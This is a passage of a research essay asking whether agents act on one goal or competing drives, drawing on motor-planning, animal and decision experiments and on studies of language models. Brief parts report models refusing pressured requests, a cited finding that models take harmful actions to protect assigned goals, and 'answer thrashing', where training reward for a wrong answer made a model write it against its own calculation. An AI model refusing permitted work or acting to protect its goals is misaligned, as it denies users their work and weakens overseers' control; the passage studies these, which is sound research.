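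Adrian Haith, David Huberdeau and John Krakauer offered another explanation in *Hedging Your Bets* (2015). Someone who doesn't yet know the target may aim for the middle because it leaves less distance to cover whichever target turns out to be real. Suppose that heading straight for one target succeeds half the time, when the guess is right, and that starting down the middle leaves enough time to correct course in 90 per cent of slow reaches but only 30 per cent of fast ones. A person should then aim for the middle when moving slowly and guess when moving fast. Automatic averaging, by contrast, would produce intermediate movements at both speeds.

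Wong and Haith (2017), in *Motor planning flexibly optimizes performance under uncertainty about task goals*, varied the required movement speed and found that people aimed between the targets only at slower speeds, where doing so measurably improved performance. Alhussein and Smith (2021), in *Motor planning under uncertainty*, agree that this shows the brain doesn't have to average its plans for the two targets. But they point out that a demand for speed may encourage people to pick a target before they move, so the brain might still average its plans in slower reaches, when people do aim for the middle.

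To test this, Alhussein and Smith kept the intermediate movements and examined the forces people used to make them. Sixteen people held a robotic handle that pushed the hand sideways as it moved, one way during reaches to a left or right target and the opposite way during reaches to a central target. With practice, they learned to push back against each force. The researchers then showed the left and right targets together and removed one after the hand had moved 3 centimetres.

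If the brain averages its plans for the two side targets, people should push back as they would for a side target, even while the hand moves straight ahead. If it plans one movement up the middle, they should push in the opposite direction, as they would for the central target. The measured forces were significantly closer to those for the central target.

In a second experiment, a virtual obstacle blocked the direct path to one of the two targets. Averaging predicted that people would copy part of the detour they had learned for that target, even where this took the hand closer to the obstacle. Instead, they steered away from the obstacle. Alhussein and Smith note that an earlier obstacle experiment seemed to support averaging only because both explanations predicted the same movement.

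Nashed, Diamond and colleagues (2017), in *Grip force when reaching with target uncertainty provides evidence for motor optimization over averaging*, used the same logic with a hand-held object that needed a strong grip when moved towards either side but only a light one when moved straight ahead. They too favour optimisation. However, a later study of reaching, *Different planning policies for the initial movement velocity*, describes the cause of averaging behaviour as still under debate.

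Everyone in these experiments presumably had one goal, to reach whichever target turned out to be real. The results therefore show that a single goal combined with uncertainty can produce what looks like a blend of two goals. They leave open how people behave when they know exactly what both targets offer and want both.

### Compromise in polite speech

A language model can compromise through its choice of words. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, gave models short stories in which someone asks for an opinion of, for instance, a cake. The researchers told the model how many stars out of five the cake deserved and offered eight possible remarks, made up of four descriptions and their negations. They then fitted a formula that Erica Yoon and colleagues had developed for people in *Polite Speech Emerges From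 Competing Social Goals* (2020). The probability of a remark $u$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha U}$, where

$$U=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}.$$

The first term measures how well the remark lets a listener work out the true rating, and the second measures how high a rating the listener will infer. The third measures how well the remark gives the impression that the speaker strikes a certain balance, $\phi$, between informing and pleasing. A speaker with $\phi=1$ wants to seem purely informative. $\alpha$ determines how reliably the speaker picks the remark with the highest total.

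Yoon and colleagues found that people trying to be both informative and kind tended to choose indirect remarks, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". An example with only the first two terms shows when this should happen.

| Remark about a bad cake | Informative | Kind | Total with equal weights | Total with weights 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Terrible" | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
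| "Not amazing" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| "Amazing" | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With equal weights, the speaker chooses the indirect remark because it keeps more than half of each benefit. If it scored only 0.4 on both, the same speaker would choose one of the extremes. The speaker also switches to "terrible" when the weight on information passes two thirds. So a speaker can stop compromising because the available remarks have changed or because the weights have.

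Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. By default, versions that reasoned before answering leaned further towards seeming informative than versions that did not, with $\phi$ about 0.2 higher. Instructing models to be both informative and kind made $\phi$ more balanced, and telling them to make someone feel good instead of giving informative feedback made it fall sharply. People given similar goals changed much less, with $\phi$ staying between 0.36 and 0.49. In *Using Cognitive Models to Reveal Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, their account of the work for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Murthy and Qian (2025) conclude that prompts can easily make models abandon some values in favour of others.

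As with the reframed dictator games, either shifting weights or a single goal of following instructions could explain these changes. The fitted formula can't distinguish between these explanations because it assumes three utilities. The researchers tested it on responses they had left out of the fitting, and its average squared error was 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen parameters. This shows that the fitted weights carry some information, but a formula with a single utility for each remark and rating would be a fairer comparison.

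Having only eight remarks to choose from also limits how models can compromise. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) notes that models of politeness have mostly explained choices from small sets like this one, whereas people writing freely have many more ways to soften a criticism.

### Blending, picking and refusing

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), several of them at Anthropic, let models answer freely in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They were looking for conflicts in model specifications, the documents that set out how a company wants its models to behave. They had language models write requests that set two values from a list of 3,307 against each other, including versions in which the user clearly favoured one side. One of the more than 300,000 scenarios is about whether an internet company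 should charge poor rural customers less, where social equity conflicts with business effectiveness.

Twelve models answered, and a language model scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and the models diverged widely in over 70,000. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for equity in internet pricing, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability. In a summary on Anthropic's alignment blog, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the models seemed to be "taking arbitrary positions within the trade-off".

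Disagreement between models is weak evidence about how many drives any one of them has, since twelve models with twelve different fixed goals would disagree too. The pair of scores for each response could be more useful, because it distinguishes a successful blend of the two values, such as 5 and 5, from a response that favours one, such as 6 and 0. Counting these pairs for each model would show how often it blends the values, how often it favours one, and whether it switches when the user's framing changes.

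Zhang and colleagues classified refusals in the scenarios where models disagreed most. OpenAI's o3 gave the most direct refusals, often without explanation, while Claude models more often explained their concerns and suggested alternatives. When a user asked for a meme to attract teenagers to vaping, some models refused and others wrote one that encouraged quitting. The anti-vaping meme is a kind of compromise, although it would not help a user who wanted to promote vaping.

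In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) measured such responses in six models, using 100 requests that conflicted mildly with common values, such as a message with an unkind premise. A second version of each request pressed the model harder to adopt the unkind or otherwise compromised framing.

| Model | Complied fully, no pressure (%) | Asked a clarifying question, no pressure (%) | Refused but offered an alternative, under pressure (%) |
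|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35 | 60 | 91 |
| GPT-5 | 93 | 5 | 89 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96 | 2 | 61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95 | 4 | 41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 0 | 23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57 | 42 | 12 |

The models did all three, in proportions that varied with the model and the request. GPT-5 went from nearly always complying to nearly always offering an alternative when the request was pressured. This looks like a second drive taking over, but a model with one fixed ranking of responses could make the same change, because the pressured request asked for something worse. The clarifying questions resemble the reaches towards the midpoint, since a model can use them to delay committing to a response while the user's needs are unclear. If that is their function, they should disappear when the request already contains the answers.

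A flat refusal may come from a rule that doesn't allow trade-offs. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) contrasts moral judgements that weigh values against each other with those in which one consideration works like a veto. A researcher could test for a veto by steadily increasing the benefit of complying. An agent that acts on a weighted sum of values should eventually comply, while one with a veto should keep refusing. A veto still wouldn't imply two drives, because a single ranking can put every harmless response above every harmful one.

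The format of the question also affects the result, because a model that has to answer "A" or "B" can't compromise. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that models' priorities in such conflicts depend on how researchers elicit them.

### Making the middle course useless

A better test is to leave the compromise available but make it useless for both targets. An agent that compromises because of the payoffs should stop, while one that automatically averages competing tendencies should continue. In fast-reaching experiments of this kind, people stopped aiming for the middle.

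An experimenter could program the insects' virtual landscape so that both pillars recede whenever an insect heads between them. In the model of competing units, the insect's heading depends on the angle between the targets, so it should keep heading for the gap as long as that angle stays small. An insect with the single goal of reaching a perch should learn to go straight to a pillar. If it didn't, the experimenter would need to check whether it could learn to avoid an equally useless route when there was only one pillar.

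A language model that chooses one option over another may only be following an instruction not to compromise. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), for example, uses prompts that forbid compromise and demand an immediate choice between two options. A researcher could instead give a model £10,000 to divide between a clinic and a library. In one version, every pound buys medicine or books. In the other, each building costs exactly £10,000, no more money will come, and a half-finished building helps no one. A model that splits the money in the first version but funds one building in the second is responding to the payoffs.

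If the model correctly states that neither building will open but still gives £5,000 to each, the payoffs can't explain the compromise. The model might have two drives that both influence the split, or a single rule of treating both sides equally. To tell these apart, the researcher could use a conversation to strengthen the model's concern for health before it divides the money. If it has two drives, the clinic's share should rise, perhaps to £7,000, even though neither building would open. Under a rule of equal treatment, the split should stay even.

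If the compromise disappeared, that would be weaker evidence, because two drives that both respond to outcomes would not be expected to sustain a useless plan either. Suppose, for illustration, that a useless compromise would persist with probability 0.3 under competing drives and 0.05 under a single goal. Seeing it persist would multiply the odds on competing drives by 6, while seeing it disappear would reduce them by only about a quarter.

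## Dithering, slow choices and low confidence

An agent that finds two options attractive might go back and forth between them, take a long time to choose, or doubt its choice afterwards. Competing drives of about equal strength would produce all three. An agent with a single goal should also hesitate when two options are about equally good, so hesitation alone mostly shows that the choice is close. An experimenter can learn more by making both options more attractive, or by adding a small bonus to one.

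### Hovering at a distance

The psychologist Neal Miller studied rats that had learned to run down an alley for food and were then given an electric shock at the food. When he put them back in the alley, they ran part of the way, then stopped or moved back and forth. In *Experimental Studies of Conflict* (1944), Miller explained this as a conflict between approach and avoidance. Both tendencies weaken with distance from the food, but avoidance weakens faster.

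Suppose that at distance $d$ from the food, the rat's tendency to approach is $10-d$ and its tendency to avoid is $14-2d$. At a distance of 6, approach is 4 and avoidance is 2, so the rat moves closer. At a distance of 2, approach is 8 and avoidance is 10, so it retreats. The two are equal at a distance of 4, and the rat hovers there.

A rat with a single utility function could do the same. The net pull towards the food is $(10-d)-(14-2d)=d-4$, which is also how fast the utility

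$$U(d)=-\tfrac12(d-4)^2$$

rises as the rat moves closer. This utility peaks at a distance of 4, so a rat that always moved towards higher utility would make exactly the same movements. Along a straight alley, an observer can find such a utility function for any net pull that depends only on distance. Someone who sits a comfortable distance from a campfire is in the same position, and we wouldn't normally say that they were in conflict.

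An agent with one goal can also move back and forth. A thermostat has one target temperature, but the room's temperature swings above and below it if the heating responds late. Making the rat hungrier does little to distinguish one goal from competing drives. If approach rises to $12-d$, the resting point moves to a distance of 2, but a hungrier rat with one goal would also accept more risk for food.

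The two accounts may predict different behaviour if both tendencies become stronger by the same amount. If each gains 10, the rat still rests at a distance of 4, but with opposing pulls of 16 instead of 6. The net pull is the same, so the single utility function predicts no change in behaviour, but two strong drives might make the rat more agitated than two weak ones.

### Hungry and thirsty mice

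Richman, Ticea and colleagues (2023), in *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time*, gave hungry and thirsty mice hundreds of choices between water and salted liquid food. Each mouse's head was held still, with the two spouts equally far from its mouth. A smell signalled that both rewards were available, and the mouse's first lick determined which one it received.

To maximise its chance of survival, a forager should alternate between food and water once it needs them equally. The mice instead took the same reward many times in a row and then suddenly switched. When their hunger and thirst were roughly balanced, they repeated their previous choice more than 90 per cent of the time. Across all sessions, the fitted chance of ending a run was about 6 per cent per choice, which implies an average run of about 16 choices. A mouse's last choice predicted its next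 one better than its hunger and thirst did.

Richman and colleagues explain this with a model in which the brain's state moves like a ball in a landscape with one hollow for food and another for water. Hunger and thirst deepen the hollows, and random jolts occasionally knock the ball from one into the other. The model correctly predicted that mice would be more likely to switch after a longer wait between choices. When the researchers stimulated thirst-producing neurons in mice that were only hungry, the mice sometimes switched to water, and then kept choosing it for at least ten seconds after the stimulation ended. This is good evidence that thirst can change separately from hunger, though a mouse with one goal would also drink if the stimulation misled it about how much water it needed.

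Defenders of a single goal can explain the long runs by the cost of switching. Larkin and McFarland argued in *The Cost of Changing from One Activity to Another* (1978) that changing activity has a cost of its own, which an animal should take into account. Suppose the forager loses $K$ every time it switches, and otherwise wants to keep $f^2+w^2$ low, where $f$ and $w$ are its deficits of food and water. This sum equals $\tfrac12(f+w)^2+\tfrac12(f-w)^2$, so only the second part depends on how it divides its choices. Over a run of $n$ meals, $f-w$ falls from $n/2$ to $-n/2$, and its square averages $n^2/12$. The average loss per choice is then

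$$\frac{n^2}{24}+\frac{K}{n},$$

which is lowest when $n=\sqrt[3]{12K}$. Doubling the length of the runs therefore takes eight times the switching cost.

Switching seems to take too little effort to explain runs of 16. The mice only had to lick in a different direction. In another version, they moved freely and had to cross the chamber to collect each reward after pressing a lever. Each trip took them through the centre, equally far from the food and water levers, but they still made long runs. The timing of the switches is also hard to explain. A forager that knew its deficits should switch whenever one need got far enough ahead of the other, which would make its runs fairly similar in length. But the mice's runs varied as much as they would if the chance of ending a run were the same at every choice.

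Someone who thinks the mice have a single goal might reply that switching takes mental effort and that the mice are unsure how hungry and thirsty they are. To test whether switching takes effort, experimenters could add a delay after every switch and measure how much longer the runs become. They could also deprive mice of food and water more severely, but still equally. The single-goal forager's best run length depends only on the difference between its needs, so it shouldn't change. In the landscape model, both hollows would be deeper, so the ball would escape less often and the runs should get longer. The experimenters would need a separate measure of need, because Richman and colleagues inferred hunger and thirst from how much each mouse later ate and drank.

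Offering thirsty mice two spouts of plain water would also help. If the mice still made long runs with sudden switches, the runs would not depend on having two needs.

### Why close choices are slow

In the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978), an agent gathers noisy evidence about which of two options is better. It keeps a running total that starts at zero, and chooses one option if the total reaches $a$ and the other if it reaches $-a$. The total changes at an average rate $v$, called the drift, and $s$ measures the noise. The mean time to reach a decision is

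$$T=\frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right),$$

and the probability of choosing the better option is $1/(1+e^{-2av/s^2})$.

Researchers who apply the model to preferences usually make the drift proportional to the difference in value between the options. With $a=s=1$, a drift of 2 gives a mean time of 0.48, and the agent picks the better option 98 per cent of the time. With a drift of 0.5, the mean time is 0.92 and the agent picks the better option 73 per cent of the time. The agent takes nearly twice as long over the closer choice, and chooses less consistently, although it has only one scale of value. Even if the options are exactly equal, the mean time is only 1, because noise eventually pushes the total to one of the bounds.

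Some psychologists have nevertheless treated slow choices as a sign of conflict between two mental processes. On this view, a quick, automatic process favours one option, and a slower, deliberate process sometimes overrides it. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) show how this inference can go wrong.

The researchers first asked 25 people to make 70 choices between a selfish and a generous division of money. Selfish choices took 2.8 seconds and generous ones 3.1. People chose the selfish option 64 per cent of the time, and the more often someone chose it, the slower their generous choices were compared with their selfish ones. People who chose each option about equally often showed almost no difference. The researchers then fitted a utility function to each person's choices and compared choices with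 the same gap in utility between the two options. In this comparison, generous choices were no slower than selfish ones, so the overall difference in speed need not mean that people had to overcome a selfish impulse.

In a second set of data, 41 people chose between \$25 immediately and a larger sum later. They took about as long to choose the immediate money as the later sum. When Krajbich and colleagues kept only the trials in which the immediate money was especially attractive, people appeared to choose it about a tenth of a second faster than the later sum. Krajbich and colleagues also repeated an experiment in which people who gave more to a shared fund had responded faster. By changing how much each contribution returned to the group, they could reproduce, remove or reverse this pattern.

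Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) replied in defence of the two-process theory in *Rethinking fast and slow*. Krajbich and colleagues accept that people may have a bias towards cooperation that time pressure would strengthen, but deny that speed alone can establish it. A review, *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, similarly warns that it is too early for firm conclusions about response times and social preferences. It cites Merkel and Lohse, who found no evidence that fairness is intuitive once they allowed for how difficult each person found the choice.

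These results are evidence against a separate slow process behind generosity, but they don't show that people have only one motive. The fitted utility functions weight both the chooser's money and the other person's, and two drives with fixed weights would produce the same response times.

### Doubtful choices

A person with one scale of value could also report low confidence, because they noticed that the evidence was weak or noisy on a particular occasion. In *Confidence in Value-Based Choice* (2013), Benedetto De Martino and colleagues asked people to choose between snacks and say how confident they were, and measured how much each person would pay for each snack. People were more confident when the snacks differed more in value, and their confident choices followed those values more closely than their doubtful ones did.

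Shapiro and Grafton (2020), in *Subjective value then confidence in human ventromedial prefrontal cortex*, studied a choice closer to Miller's. They offered 28 people money combined with a painful shock and recorded brain activity while each person decided whether to accept. The researchers estimated one overall value for each offer and calculated confidence from its square, so clearly good and clearly bad offers both gave high confidence. Activity in a region at the front of the brain followed this confidence measure when people committed to a choice. A single number can therefore describe part of an approach-avoidance conflict, but the researchers assumed that number and did not test it against a model with two separate drives.

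Confidence depends on more than how close the options are. According to *Neural and computational underpinnings of biased confidence in human reinforcement learning*, the best explanation of people's confidence combines the difference between the options with the value of the one they chose. Someone choosing between two poor options may therefore be less confident than someone choosing between two good ones, even if the difference is the same. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* reports that the prospect of winning money raises confidence and the prospect of losing it lowers confidence, even when difficulty and performance are the same. A researcher who compares confidence across choices should therefore keep the stakes the same.

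### Making both options stronger

An experimenter can improve on a simple comparison of response times by adding the same amount to the value of both options, for example raising them from 3 and 2 to 9 and 8. If the drift depends only on the difference between the values, the choice should take equally long in both cases.

Other models with a single scale of value predict a faster choice when the better option is worth more. In a race model, each option has its own running total, and the agent chooses the option whose total reaches a bound first. If the bound is 12 and each total grows by the option's value every second, the agent chooses the better option after 4 seconds when it is worth 3, and after about 1.3 seconds when it is worth 9.

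In attention models, a person gives less weight to whichever option they aren't looking at. Suppose they give it 0.3 of its full weight. With options worth 3 and 2, looking at the better one produces a drift of $3-0.3\times2=2.4$ towards it, and looking at the other produces a drift of $2-0.3\times3=1.1$ the opposite way. With options worth 9 and 8, the drifts are 6.6 and 5.3. If the person looks at each option half the time, the average drift towards the better one is 0.65 in both cases. But the swings are larger in the second case, so the accumulated drift is likely to reach a decision bound sooner.

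If drives block each other, so that a stronger hunger also suppresses drinking more and a stronger thirst also suppresses eating more, the animal may instead take longer to start either when both are strong. None of the three simpler models predicts this. A single-goal agent might still slow down if its errors grew with the size of the values, since it would then find 9 and 8 harder to tell apart than 3 and 2. Measuring how reliably the agent picks the larger of two amounts of the same reward would test for this.

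Instructions also affect how quickly people choose. Romy Frömer, Carolyn Dean Wolf and Amitai Shenhav (2019) asked people to pick either the best or the worst item from a set. When the sets were more valuable, people were faster to pick the best item but slower to pick the worst. So a faster choice between valuable options may show only that the options suit the task.

### Adding a small bonus

If an agent with one utility function values two options exactly equally, adding a penny to either should settle the choice. The penny may not be enough for an agent with two drives that can each veto a change.

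In the earlier example of the two holidays, the drive for the mountains and the drive for the sea would each block a swap that took away its preferred holiday, even if the swap came with an extra penny.

Wentworth argues in *Why Subagents?* that drives with vetoes can reproduce any preferences over finitely many options, as long as the preferences contain no cycles. The smallest number of drives needed is called the order dimension, which is two for the holidays. An observer can work out this number from the agent's choices, but it need not match the number of parts inside the agent. The observer should again offer swaps between identical options to check that the agent doesn't just find swapping a nuisance.

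A noisy agent makes the test harder. In the drift-diffusion example with $a=s=1$, a bonus that raised the drift from 0 to 0.05 would raise the chance of choosing that option from 50 to only 52.5 per cent. The expected increase would equal two standard errors only after about 1,600 choices. With fewer choices, an observer could easily mistake a slight preference for a veto. Trying bonuses of many sizes would be better. An agent with a single noisy valuation should choose the improved option gradually more often as the bonus grows, whereas a veto should keep the agent's choices unchanged until the bonus is large enough to satisfy the drive that was blocking the trade.

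The test works less well on Miller's rat, because the rat can respond by moving slightly. Adding 0.1 to the approach tendency shifts the rat's resting point from 4 to 3.9, and a similar change to a single utility function would shift its peak by the same amount.

Drives with vetoes might also learn to cooperate. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell withdraw the earlier claim that an agent loses nothing by having gaps in its preferences, like the one between the two holidays. They imagine sharing a pizza. Wentworth prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, while Lorell prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. If they have mushroom, Wentworth vetoes a swap for anchovy. If they have anchovy, Lorell vetoes a swap for pepperoni. If those are the only swaps available and they start with mushroom, they are stuck with it, even though both would prefer pepperoni.

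They can do better by agreeing in advance that John will allow the first swap and David the second. If one swap would come up much more often than the other, the bargain could be unfair, so they let chance decide whether each promise takes effect. They set the probabilities so that they expect to end up with anchovy as often as before. The only overall change is that they sometimes get pepperoni, which both prefer, instead of mushroom. Once such bargains had filled every gap in the agent's preferences, adding a small bonus to one of two tied options would settle the tie, even though the agent had once had two drives.

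The post acknowledges that the argument needs more work. If the drives disagree about which trades are likely, there may be no probabilities that suit both. The drives also look ahead when they bargain but consider only the next pizza when they trade. In a comment on the post, Thornley objects that the argument covers only one rule for an agent with gaps in its preferences, a "myopic veto rule" that rejects any trade that either drive dislikes. The rule he proposed for the two holidays avoids the loss without filling the gaps.

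If a small bonus settles the choice, the agent may have one goal or several drives that have already reached a bargain. An observer could look for bargaining by repeating the same kinds of offer many times. If the drives learn to cooperate, the agent should become less resistant to small bonuses. A single-goal agent might also become less resistant if swapping gets easier with practice, so the observer should keep including swaps between identical options.

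### Long reasoning in language models

The length of a language model's chain of thought looks like a natural counterpart to a person's response time. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares the two on questions that require choosing the best explanation. Longer questions took people more time to read, so the researchers removed the effect of question length. GPT-OSS-120B still tended to write more reasoning on the questions that took people longer.

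*Think Fast* (2026) also found that reasoning length tracks difficulty. It compared how long models reasoned about a question with how accurately models answered it without reasoning. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the rank correlation between the two was about −0.7, so the model generally reasoned longer on questions that were hard to answer immediately. These findings are consistent with a single goal of answering correctly, since a question can prompt longer reasoning without involving rival values.

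A long answer may not mean that the question was hard. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models often write far too much about simple problems and too little about complex ones. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls the number of tokens a coarse measure of the computation involved. Models can also get stuck in loops. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on mathematics problems with scrambled layouts, and one small Nemotron model wrote an average of 27,000 tokens on one type of scrambled problem and got none right. The paper calls such loops "cognitive thrashing", though the model had no competing values to reconcile.

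Words such as "wait" and "hmm" are also weak evidence of conflict. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that making a small model less likely to produce these and similar words barely changed its accuracy on mathematics problems and shortened its responses by about 1,000 tokens. If the words had expressed a conflict that the model needed to resolve, we might expect suppressing them to lower its accuracy more.

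Researchers can also look for conflict inside a model. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) examines the internal activity of models reading dilemmas that set two moral principles against each other. The researchers could link only about a tenth of this activity to individual principles, and the two principles contributed about equally to that share. The paper suggests that the model holds both moral claims "in tension" before it makes a judgement. But any reader has to represent both sides of a dilemma to understand it, whatever their own values. To show that these representations act as drives, researchers would have to strengthen one and see whether the model's choice changes.

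### Answer thrashing

Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a more striking kind of dithering called "answer thrashing", in which the model sometimes switched repeatedly between two answers to the same problem during training. In one example, the model correctly worked out that a triangle had an area of 24 square centimetres but kept writing 48. It wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", later blamed a demon, and finally gave 48 as its answer.

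Anthropic often saw this on problems where training had rewarded the wrong answer. For the triangle, the model had received a higher reward for 48. Researchers traced that answer to a feature (a recurring pattern of activity inside the model) that promoted saying "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. This suggests that the model had memorised the wrong answer, which then conflicted with its calculation.

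The conflict in the example is between rival answers, and nothing suggests that writing 48 serves another of the model's goals. A model with the single goal of answering correctly could behave this way if a memorised response kept interfering. Rival answers can influence a model even without such training. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers gave models correct working that ended with a wrong answer. Phi-3-mini's accuracy was 33 per cent when the working ended with the correct answer and zero when it ended with the wrong one, which the model repeated 47 per cent of the time.

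Shard theorists could still count the pull towards 48 as a very narrow drive. Reward created it, a particular context activates it, and its strength could probably change without affecting the model's arithmetic. Changing the triangle's measurements would show how narrow it is. If the model then calculated the new area without difficulty, the pull would apply only to one memorised problem, and we would learn little from it about the model's broader values.

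The signs of distress don't identify the kind of conflict either. A feature Anthropic associates with panic and anxiety was active during answer thrashing, but also during many long chains of reasoning that expressed no distress. Another, associated with frustration, was active when the model failed to solve an integral because every method led back to where it started. Anthropic also scores models for "internal conflict", which it defines as tension between incompatible "beliefs, drives, or values". Opus 4.6 scored lower than its predecessor, but the score combines beliefs with drives, so it can't show which of them changed.

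Answer thrashing seems to be rare. Anthropic did not see this kind of distress in ordinary pilot use of Opus 4.6. According to *Answer Thrashing*, an online summary of the company's findings, it occurred in about 0.01 per cent of transcripts of the later Claude Mythos Preview, roughly 70 per cent less often than in Opus 4.6.

Researchers could look for rival values using everyday moral dilemmas, such as the 1,360 used in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025). Each dilemma has two possible actions and a list of the values that favour each one. Researchers could find the dilemmas on which a model chooses each action about half the time, then compare those where the values on both sides are weak with those where they are strong. For instance, a model might be as evenly split over telling a small lie to spare a friend's feelings as over committing a serious crime to keep a friend safe.

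If only the closeness of the options matters, the model should reason for about equally long in both cases. If it has drives that block each other, it may reason for longer, or change its mind more often, when both drives are strong. A model with one goal might do the same if training had taught it to deliberate longer over serious subjects. The researchers should include equally serious questions in which only one value is at stake but the facts are uncertain, such as which of two treatments would save more lives. If the model hesitates more over the dilemmas than over these questions, that would be better evidence of competing drives.

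## Self-binding and precommitment

*Self-binding*, or precommitment, means giving up one's own future options or attaching a penalty to them. An agent that expects a rival drive to prevail later can bind itself beforehand, as Ainslie's smoker does by throwing the cigarettes away in the morning.

This looks like conflict because an agent with one stable goal should have no use for it. Such an agent can ignore anything it doesn't want, so a menu of options is worth exactly as much to it as the best option on the menu. If menu $B$ contains everything on menu $A$ and more, then

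$$\max_{x\in A}u(x)\le\max_{x\in B}u(x).$$

A shorter menu can be as good as a longer one but never better, so the agent shouldn't pay anything to shorten its menu. This assumes that nobody else reacts to the menu and that the agent will choose from it without error or effort.

### Pigeons that give up a choice

Rachlin and Green (1972), in *Commitment, Choice and Self-Control*, gave pigeons a choice between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. The birds always took the smaller meal. The researchers then added an earlier choice between two paths, each with a delay of $T$ seconds. One path led to the same choice of meals, and the other led to the larger meal alone. When $T$ was short, the pigeons chose the path with both meals and then took the smaller one. When $T$ was long, they chose the path with only the larger meal, giving up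 the smaller meal that they always took when it was available.

In Ainslie's *Impulse Control in Pigeons* (1974), a bird that pecked a key got a little food at once, and a bird that held back got more food later. Most of the birds pecked on more than 95 per cent of trials. Ainslie also gave them an earlier key of a different colour, and pecking it stopped the tempting option from becoming available. Three of the ten pigeons consistently pecked this key, but not when it didn't block the tempting option, so they weren't just pecking any coloured key. The other seven may not have learned what the early key did, or may not have wanted its effect.

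Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981), in *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, tested the change of preference directly by delaying both meals. All six pigeons preferred the smaller meal when it was almost immediate, but had switched to the larger one by the time the smaller was eight seconds away. When the researchers removed the added delay, four birds went back to the smaller meal. The other two kept choosing the larger, perhaps out of habit.

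Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2012) point out in *Don’t Let Me Do That!* that ordinary reward learning could teach an animal such as a pigeon to choose the binding option, even if it doesn't foresee that it would otherwise act impatiently.

### How delay can reverse a preference

Suppose an agent values a reward of size $A$ that is $D$ days away at

$$V=\frac{A}{1+D}.$$

In one form of hyperbolic discounting, the present value of a reward is its size divided by one plus the delay in days. A reward of 10 now is worth 10, and a reward of 15 in two days is worth 5, so the agent takes the 10. If both rewards are ten days further off, the smaller is worth 10/11, or 0.91, and the larger 15/13, or 1.15. The agent now prefers the larger reward, but it will change its mind when the smaller one is less than three days away. Ten days ahead, it therefore has a reason to bind its later self, and would give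 up as much as 0.24 units of immediate reward to do so.

An agent that discounts exponentially, multiplying value by the same factor $\gamma$ for each day of delay, has no such reason to bind itself, because the larger reward is worth $1.5\gamma^2$ times as much as the smaller one however far away both are.

The pigeons' reversals are therefore evidence against a fixed ranking with exponential discounting. They are weaker evidence of a second drive, since the birds wanted only grain. A defender of the single goal could also blame their sense of time. If an agent discounts at a constant rate but experiences a delay of $D$ as $\ln(1+D)$, the value of a reward is

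$$A\,e^{-\ln(1+D)}=\frac{A}{1+D},$$

which is the hyperbolic formula again. Researchers could check this by testing how pigeons judge intervals. With $D$ in seconds, a bird with this sense of time would treat 2 seconds, not 4, as halfway between no delay and 8 seconds.

Kurth-Nelson and Redish favour an explanation in which the agent has several parts. They compared four simulated learners designed to discount hyperbolically, and only one precommitted. That one consists of many smaller learners working in parallel, each discounting exponentially at its own rate. In a simple example with two smaller learners, an impatient one multiplies value by 0.5 for each day of delay, a patient one multiplies it by 0.95, and the agent follows their average.

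| | 10 now | 15 in 2 days | 10 in 10 days | 15 in 12 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient learner | 10.0 | 3.8 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Patient learner | 10.0 | 13.5 | 6.0 | 8.1 |
| Average | 10.0 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 4.1 |

Neither learner ever changes its preference, but their average does, because the impatient learner hardly values anything ten days away. The learners' fixed, equal weights would normally make them equivalent to a single goal, but this agent measures every delay afresh from the present. To keep its original ranking, after ten days it would have to give the impatient learner about 1/600 of the patient learner's weight. It keeps the weights equal instead, so the impatient learner gains more influence than the original plan gave it as the rewards get closer.

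Kurth-Nelson and Redish also consider an instinctive pull towards food that is about to arrive, which would add to the food's value only at the last moment. Such a pull might explain an odd result in *Commitment using punishment* (1996). Pigeons could choose a path on which taking the smaller, sooner meal brought a punishment. They chose this path more often when the delay was longer, but occasionally took the smaller meal anyway. An agent that correctly foresaw taking the smaller meal would have had no reason to risk the punishment, although a pigeon with one goal might peck the wrong key by mistake now and then.

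### Temptation without a change of preference

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, explain self-binding with a single preference that never changes. Their agent ranks menus in the morning and picks a meal from one of them at lunchtime. A menu $A$ is worth

$$U(A)=\max_{x\in A}\big[u(x)+v(x)\big]-\max_{y\in A}v(y).$$

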